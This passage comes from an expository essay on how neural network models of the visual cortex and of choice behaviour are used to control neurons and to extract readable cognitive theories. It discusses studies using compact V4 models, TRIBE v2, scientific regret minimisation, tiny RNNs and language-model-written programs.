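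Ponce and colleagues found that the evolved images excited the neurons more than images optimised with convolutional models of those neurons, so the encoding models they used did not fully capture what excites these cells. They do not claim to have found the best possible image for any neuron, and they doubt that every neuron has only one.

### Larger models, and models small enough to read

Encoding models have since become more elaborate. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a model of the mouse visual cortex whose predictions change over time. One part uses the mouse's eye position to determine what it can see, another represents its running and pupil size, and a large recurrent core combines this information. The model can predict responses to kinds of stimulus it was not trained on, which makes it more useful for designing experiments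 but not necessarily easier to understand.

In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a model of macaque V4 with 60 million parameters, then found models with roughly 12,000 parameters that were nearly as accurate.

Their preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023), describes the method more clearly. A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11 per cent of the variance in a typical neuron's responses, after correction for noise. So the researchers ran 12 million natural images through the large model and trained the small network to copy its predictions. They then removed filters that contributed little, producing one compact model for each neuron. The typical compact model explained 55 per cent of the variance, compared with 60 per cent for the large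 model and 45 per cent for the best standard image classifier.

The researchers also tested the compact models on real neurons. Synthesised images produced about 2.5 times the average response to a randomly chosen natural image, and natural images that the models selected from a collection of 500,000 produced about 2.4 times. The models had predicted a clear advantage for the synthesised images, so they evidently overestimated responses to unnatural images. The result also suggests that a claim to have driven neurons beyond their natural range depends heavily on how many natural images the experimenters tried.

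In a subtler test, Cowley and colleagues used adversarial images. They changed the pixels of a natural image by an average of only 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction the model predicted would most increase or decrease a neuron's firing. The neurons' responses changed strongly in the predicted directions. This result is unlikely to be an accident, because most small changes to an image have little effect on a neuron.

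A compact model typically has about 160 filters, few enough to show in one diagram. Cowley and colleagues found that the models begin with similar filters and differ mainly in how they combine them. They worked out how one model detects dots and used this to propose a circuit for dot-selective neurons in V4. This partly provides the explanation that critics of opaque networks have asked for, since it identifies steps between the image and the response. The proposed circuit is still a hypothesis about the brain, because a small model can reproduce a neuron's responses without reproducing its circuit, much as two networks can compute exclusive-or in different ways.

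Compression may help with human brain scans too. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025) modelled voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures, and searched 10,000 photographs for the ones each voxel's model responded to most. It reports that a voxel's top images were more like one another when the model was compressed, which should make it easier to say what the voxel responds to.

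### Seven areas of a modelled human brain

*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier studies that used related methods to target activity in the human visual cortex. The paper itself used an image generator to make images that raised the predicted response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. As with the evolved images, some of the content in these images may come from the generator.

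In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) therefore worked without one. TRIBE v2 is a Meta model that predicts human brain activity, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), at about 20,000 points on the cortex. For vision, it uses the activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent kept both networks fixed and synthesised still images for seven visual areas, subtracting the average prediction for the rest of the cortex so that the images would not simply excite the whole cortex. They made five images per area with the same settings, each from a different random start.

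| Target area | What the area is known for | What the images showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 to V4 (four areas) | Edges, then larger and more complex shapes | Small edges in V1, growing to larger curves in V4 |
| MT | Motion | Streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Parts resembling eyes, noses and mouths |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and places | Parallel straight lines, with no obvious scene |

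The face-like parts are the most striking result, because the method of drawing the images did not favour faces. It did favour smooth images, because Bladon and Bent left out the finest waves and penalised strong ones, but that preference cannot produce eyes.

The evidence for the other areas is more mixed. The image for V2 had a higher predicted response in V1 than in V2, and the image for V3 had a higher one in V4 than in V3. Bladon and Bent say they are least comfortable interpreting the place area. They also knew which area each image was for and what neuroscientists would expect to see. A better test would be to ask people without this knowledge to match the images to the areas.

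The strongest image for the face area had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. The comparison used only one photograph, and another might have scored higher. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero, which here is roughly the average response. Measured from the score for random noise, −0.020, the ratio is about 3.6 to 1.

Both figures are TRIBE v2's predictions. Bladon and Bent carried out only the third step of the loop, synthesis, using a model that Meta had already fitted to brain recordings. They did not show the images to anyone in a scanner. Cowley and colleagues' models overestimated the effect of synthesised images on real neurons, so TRIBE v2's predictions may also be too high. The study is evidence about what TRIBE v2 has learned, but the images might excite a real face area less than an ordinary portrait does.

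The image with the highest prediction was not the most recognisable face. In their main figure, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face-area images with the clearest face their method produced, and they recommend choosing examples by eye. Choosing by eye may be reasonable for illustration, but it makes the method look more reliable at producing faces than it is.

### What control of a neuron shows

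If a synthesised image drives a neuron as strongly as the encoding model predicted, the model must have captured something about the neuron's tuning (how its response depends on the image). This is stronger evidence than accurate predictions on more photographs like those used for fitting, because a model that relied on some accidental property of those photographs would probably fail on an image made to exploit its predictions.

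This evidence mainly concerns images that drive a neuron close to its maximum response, and as with artificial units, these leave much of the tuning undetermined. Walker and colleagues used both the synthesised image and the linear model's best image as linear filters, scoring other images by how well they matched each one. The linear model's image predicted a neuron's responses better than the synthesised image did.

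Researchers can also test images other than the one that excites a neuron most. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) synthesised varied images that should all keep a V1 neuron active. Control images, made by changing the best image in random directions, were closer to it pixel by pixel than the synthesised images were, but produced only 55 per cent of the response. So the model had correctly identified which changes matter to the neuron. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) also synthesised the images that should excite a neuron least, because a neuron that responds somewhat to most images may convey information by responding weakly.

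Even a complete account of a neuron's tuning may not show what the neuron contributes to perception. A V4 neuron that responds to dots might help an animal see dots, judge the texture of a surface, or find the eyes in a face, depending on which other neurons use its signal. A synthesised image cannot show which role the neuron plays, because the image reaches the brain through the eye and changes the activity of many neurons at once. If a monkey then behaved as if it had seen dots, the target neuron might not have contributed to that behaviour.

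Some researchers give control more weight. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) presents closed-loop experiments as a way to move from correlations to causal evidence, and suggests controlling one brain region while measuring the effect on another. James DiCarlo, one of the researchers behind the V4 study, set aside the dispute about understanding. "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful," he said in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* (2019). Crook and Kästner consider control part of understanding, since a person who understands a phenomenon should be able to intervene on it.

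Someone who can raise a neuron's firing at will seems to understand more about it than someone who cannot. But she understands only the relation between images and firing, and the closed-loop experiments give causal evidence only about that relation. The same limit applies when an experimenter uses images to control one region and measures another, unless she can rule out that the image affected the second region by another route.

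A more direct method is to stimulate the neurons without showing an image. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025) used this method in V1 to study illusory contours, edges that an observer sees although nothing in the picture marks them. When the experimenters used light to activate neurons that responded specifically to these contours, V1 produced the rest of the activity pattern that normally accompanies an illusory contour. Activating neurons that responded to segments of the picture did not complete the pattern in V1, but it did produce a representation of the contour in higher visual areas. Preferred images could have shown what excites each group of neurons, but not that their signals have different effects.

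## Getting a stated theory out of a network that predicts behaviour

If a network predicts people's choices well, the choices must follow some regularity, but the predictions alone do not reveal that regularity. Some researchers therefore use networks to find a theory short enough to write down. Most of this work concerns simple choices, such as which of two options to try next, because a short theory is more likely to succeed there than in vision.

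### The network as a yardstick

Psychologists usually improve a model by looking at its largest errors. In a very large dataset, many of these are noise. Suppose 20 per cent of people would give a certain answer to a question. If 100 people answer it, the observed share will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. But among 10,000 such questions, the largest error will be about 15 points by chance alone. A psychologist who starts with the largest errors will find these chance errors before a case where the model is really wrong by 10 points.

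Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed comparing the model with a network instead:

1. Train a network to predict the responses as well as possible.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same data.
3. Find the cases where the two predictions differ most.
4. Work out what these cases have in common and add it to the readable model.
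5. Repeat until the two predict about equally well.

The method is called *scientific regret minimisation* because it counts only the errors that the readable model could have avoided. Let f be the true share of people who give an answer, y the observed share, g the readable model's prediction, and σ² the variance of the noise. The average squared difference between data and model is

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ².

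Replacing y with the network's prediction, n, removes σ² but brings in the network's own errors:

E(n − g)² = E(f − g)² + E[2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²].

The network is the better yardstick if the last term is smaller than σ², which requires a lot of data. Nobody knows f, so researchers cannot check this condition directly. Agrawal and colleagues assumed it was met once the network predicted better than the readable model.

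They tried the method on 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a driverless car should kill. Their readable model gave each kind of character a value and penalised a side if its characters were crossing illegally or if the car had to swerve to save them. It had 22 adjustable numbers, compared with over 3,000 in the network.

In the case where the model differed most from the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3 to 25.5 per cent made the equivalent choice. The readable model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent, both within that range, so the fault was probably in the data.

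The readable model's largest differences from the network were more useful. They came from dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally. In one, the readable model predicted that 69.9 per cent of participants would kill the person, the network predicted 27.2 per cent, and the actual figure was 30.1 per cent. The readable model had summed the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving, and the total outweighed the person's greater value. The researchers therefore added a rule that people come before animals, along with similar rules for age and other differences. In later rounds, they added combinations of these rules.

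| Model | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Original readable model | 75.6% |
| After one round of changes | 76.0% |
| After four rounds | 76.8% |
| Network | 76.8% |

The gain is small, but there was little room for improvement. Even a model that predicted the majority's choice in every dilemma would be right only 80.4 per cent of the time.

The better evidence comes from three preregistered experiments that Agrawal and colleagues ran with new participants. In one, people choosing between saving a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans. In another, people made more allowance for children crossing illegally when no adult was with them, and three of the four predicted differences were significant. These results could have contradicted the theory, whereas the readable model was bound to get closer to the network as the researchers kept correcting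 it.

The revised model partly explains what produces the effect. It identifies the properties of a dilemma that influence people's choices, but not the steps by which a person reaches a decision. The model adds up weights and converts the total into a probability, but people may not decide this way. The method could also miss a real peculiarity of one dilemma if the network smoothed it out.

Researchers have used the same approach on other kinds of decision. Oh and Gobet describe a 2021 study by Joshua Peterson and colleagues, who trained a network on about 13,000 choices between gambles. It captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, including how the value people put on an outcome depends on context. They also describe a network trained on 82.8 million moves in the board game 4-in-a-row. This network revealed where a model of planning failed, and nobody could have detected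 those failures from the raw data.

Large datasets like these are rare. In *Centaur*, the researchers used their general model of human choices, also called Centaur, as the benchmark for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to explain the participants' behaviour. It proposed a two-step strategy, which they turned into a readable model. They then refined this model by looking for responses that Centaur predicted but the readable model did not. Using a general model as the benchmark makes the method much easier to use, at least for the kinds of experiment Centaur was trained on.

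### Networks with one to four units

A small enough network can also be the theory itself. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks to the choices of individual animals and people in six tasks. In one task, reversal learning, a monkey chose between two options, one rewarded 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. At some point the reward rates switched without warning.

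The networks were recurrent, so each unit's activation carried information from one trial to the next. The researchers compared them with more than 30 standard models, which also carry a few changing quantities forward, such as the estimated value of each option. In the animal tasks, a network with a given number of units always predicted new choices better than any standard model with the same number of changing quantities. Predictions stopped improving beyond two units for monkeys doing reversal learning, and beyond four for mice doing a more complicated task.

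The comparison is partly unfair because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while the standard models have 2 to 10, so it can learn much more complicated rules. However, the researchers tested all the models on trials not used for fitting, so the networks did not do better just by memorising the data. They describe some of the networks' improvements as numerically modest.

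### Reading a network from a plot

With one unit, a single number describes everything the network carries forward. Li and colleagues express it as

L = ln(P(A)/P(B)),

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing options A and B next. L is 0 when the animal is indifferent, positive when it prefers A, and negative when it prefers B. To read the network, they plot the change in L after each trial against its value before the trial, with a separate line for each combination of choice and outcome.

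An invented learner, for example, moves L halfway towards 2 when choosing A is rewarded, halfway towards −2 when choosing B is rewarded, and halfway towards 0 when there is no reward. If L starts at 1, the learner has a 73 per cent chance of choosing A.

| What happens | Change in L | New L | Chance of choosing A next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pays off | +0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Neither choice pays off | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
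| B pays off | −1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

On the plot, each outcome appears as a straight line with a slope of −0.5. The line crosses zero at the value L would reach if that outcome kept recurring, and a steeper line means the learner adapts faster.

The lines can distinguish two well-known theories. Under simple value learning, repeated failures make the animal indifferent, as in this example. Under Bayesian inference, the animal knows that one option must be the good one, so it treats a failure of A like a success of B. Repeated failures of A then lead to a strong preference for B.

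The network fitted to one monkey looked more like value learning, since failures pushed it towards indifference. But its lines were curved, which means the speed of learning depended on how strong the monkey's preference already was. None of the standard models had this property.

Li and colleagues found another unexpected rule in a two-unit network. When a choice went unrewarded, its value moved towards the value of the other option, not towards zero. Suppose A is worth 0.2 and B 0.6, and the monkey chooses A and gets no reward. If A's value moves halfway to zero, it falls to 0.1 and the gap between the options grows from 0.4 to 0.5. If it moves halfway to B's value, it rises to 0.4 and the gap shrinks to 0.2. So under the network's rule, the monkey would become more willing to try the worse option again after it went unrewarded.

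When the researchers added this rule to a standard value-learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with drift towards zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network. Critics of opaque networks wanted this kind of answer. Anyone can understand the rule without seeing the weights, and replacing it with the usual rule makes the predictions worse.

The same plots can be used on networks that have learned a task for themselves. Earlier researchers thought one such network planned ahead using a model of its task, because its choices showed a pattern typical of planning. Li and colleagues found that its plot looked much more like the plot for Bayesian inference, which can produce the same pattern of choices.

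### Making memory expensive

A network with few units can still mix several quantities in one unit. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), Miller, Eckstein and colleagues instead gave a network five internal variables and penalised it for the information each one carries. In a *disentangled* network, each variable ideally holds a single quantity.

Each variable, z, passes through a noisy channel between trials. The channel outputs a random number with mean mz and variance σ, and training adjusts both m and σ. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and one with mean 0 and variance 1:

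½(m²z² + σ − 1 − ln σ).

If m is 0 and σ is 1, the penalty is 0, but the output is pure noise and the variable carries no information from earlier trials. If z and m are 1 and σ is 0.01, the output is accurate but the penalty is about 2.3. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the penalties. With β at 0.03, this accurate memory adds about 0.07 per trial to that total, a tenth of the error from guessing between two options. With β at 0.003, it adds a tenth as much. Training therefore favours keeping information only if it reduces the prediction error by more than the penalty adds.

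Each variable also has its own small update network, whose inputs pass through similar channels. A researcher can therefore see which variables are in use and what each depends on.

Miller and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial learners whose rules they knew. One kept a separate value for each option. The network trained on its choices used just two of its five variables, and each changed only after the corresponding option was chosen. The other learner tracked the average reward and used it to adjust its preference, and the network recovered this arrangement too. So the method can find the right rules, at least given 500,000 trials from a fairly simple learner.

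They then fitted the choices of 20 rats in a similar task. The best handmade model combined a fast tendency to seek reward, a slower tendency to repeat choices, and a very slow "gambler's fallacy". The disentangled networks predicted about as well as this model with β at 0.003, and slightly better with β at 0.001.

For one rat, the network gained variables as β fell. At β = 0.03, it used one variable that mixed seeking reward with repeating choices. At 0.01, it added a slower variable for repetition. At 0.003, it added a third, very slow variable that altered how the other two were updated. The slow part of the handmade model, by contrast, affects only the choice. All three networks are readable, but they explain the same animal's behaviour differently. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks at each of several values of β and then judging which are useful.

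### Letting a language model write the theory

A short computer program is easier to read than even a small network. But gradient descent cannot search for programs directly, because there is no smooth path between them. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) searched for strategies written as programs and found some that one would not expect from the usual models of gradual learning, such as learning differently from rewarded and unrewarded trials.

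In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues used a language model to write the programs. The model repeatedly modified existing programs, and an evolutionary algorithm favoured those that best predicted the recorded choices. The resulting programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models in all three species studied. Oh and Gobet mention another 2025 method, GeCCo, in which a language model wrote readable models that matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handmade models.

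In the 2026 preprint *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues extended the search to five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. They scored each program by the typical probability it gave to the choice a subject made. The best programs beat the handmade models by 5.8 percentage points for humans and by about 0.5 to 1.4 points for the other datasets. On average, the programs did as well as ordinary recurrent networks, although the networks were 0.9 points better for humans.

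These programs were too complicated to serve as theories. By a standard measure of the effort needed to understand a program, they were nearly 13 times as complex as the handmade models. The researchers therefore ran a second search for simpler programs that kept a certain share of the best program's advantage over the handmade model.

| Advantage kept | Complexity compared with the best-fitting program | How easily the researchers understood it |
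| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 90% | 30% | Often not completely |
| At least 75% | 14% | With moderate effort |
| At least 50% | 10% | Readily |

So there is still a tradeoff between prediction and understanding. The most readable programs could lose as much as half of the improvement in prediction. But they were on average simpler than the handmade models, and nearly all the simplified programs still predicted better than those models. For these tasks, researchers could evidently get a readable theory without predicting worse than before.

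One of the new theories describes how people choose repeatedly among four options that pay between 1 and 100 points. Standard models keep a running average of each option's rewards. In the new theory, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards.

Suppose someone chooses the same option three times and gets 80, 80 and 50 points. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of one half, the standard model's running average would end at about 61. With rewards of 20, 20 and 50, it would end at about 39. The standard model therefore predicts that high early rewards make the person more likely to choose the option again. In the new theory, the option is worth 50 either way, but the other options look better after the high rewards, so the person is more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues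 found this pattern in the data.

This result is surprising, and the program shows what produces it. But the researchers checked the prediction in the same dataset they had used to find the program. Their check shows that the pattern exists and that standard models had missed it. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the new experiments on moral choices were, because the search had favoured programs that captured patterns in these data.

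Readable code can also mislead, because the language model has learned from the scientific literature and gives its variables familiar names, such as "learning rate". When the researchers first read the programs for this task, the chosen option's value seemed to change gradually. They found only after automatically removing parts of the code that replacing the value outright would do just as well.

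### When several theories fit

The three different networks obtained from one rat's choices illustrate a general problem. As with the exclusive-or networks, models with different internal steps can predict nearly the same choices, and being able to read those steps does not show which model the animal resembles. Miller and colleagues and Kasenberg and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods are not guaranteed to find the true mechanism, and they regard the results as hypotheses.

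Preferring short programs does not show which theory is correct either, because brains did not evolve to be easy for scientists to understand. It makes sense to test the simpler theory first, but its simplicity is weak evidence that it is true.

Agreement between methods gives a theory some support. In the handmade model of rats choosing between two options, the parts are independent. One of Miller and colleagues' networks had a slow variable that influenced the others, and the programs that Kasenberg and colleagues found for rats in this kind of task also had parts that interacted. Both methods seem unlikely to have produced such interactions by accident. But both used rats' choices in the same kind of task, so the interactions could reflect a regularity in those choices that has some other cause.

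### Will this work for harder tasks?

The most successful examples involve two options and many trials. Tiny networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from each animal before they outperformed standard models, and people in psychology experiments rarely do that many. To reduce this number, Li and colleagues trained a large network on all the subjects, then trained a tiny one to imitate its predictions for each individual. For one mouse, this cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, a rule found in one individual's network may partly reflect what the large network learned from the other subjects.

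The researchers used this method on data from 3,889 people in three tasks with three to six possible actions. The best networks now had 5 to 20 units, which is too many to read from a plot, so the researchers approximated each network's changes with linear equations. These equations can miss rules that apply only in certain states. Networks with two to four units still beat standard models of the same size, but they missed some of the participants' predictable behaviour.

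Researchers have tried to go further. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* applies disentangled networks to a more complex task with hidden structure, and Liu (2024) applied them to monkeys playing a competitive game. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* gives a method for turning fitted networks into short equations. But the tasks in all this work are still much simpler than recognising objects or understanding a sentence. If those abilities depend on thousands of particulars, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect, there may be no short program that describes them.

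### Experiments that could decide

The most direct way to choose between two readable theories is to create a situation in which their predictions differ. In the four-option task, an experimenter could control the payments so that everyone gets the same reward on the latest trial but different rewards before it. If high earlier rewards make people switch, that would count strongly against the running average. For the monkey, the useful trials are those on which it tries the worse option and gets nothing. If that option's value drifts towards the other's, the monkey should return to it sooner than the standard model predicts.

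Behaviour alone may not separate theories that differ only in their internal steps, so some tests have to involve the brain. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce the errors that people and animals make in a task. The networks' internal activity correctly predicted qualitative features that other researchers had already reported in recordings from macaques. This is encouraging because the networks had learned from behaviour.

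Changing the brain's activity would be a stronger test. Miller and colleagues suggest setting one of a model's variables to zero on certain trials and comparing the change in its choices with the change in an animal's choices when experimenters silence the corresponding neurons. The programs for monkeys would be a good test case because nearly all of them kept novelty and reward separate, while earlier models treated the appeal of a new image as part of its expected reward. If the programs are right, silencing the right neurons should make monkeys lose interest in new images but still learn normally from rewards. If the brain combines novelty and reward in a single value, interfering with that value should affect both behaviours.
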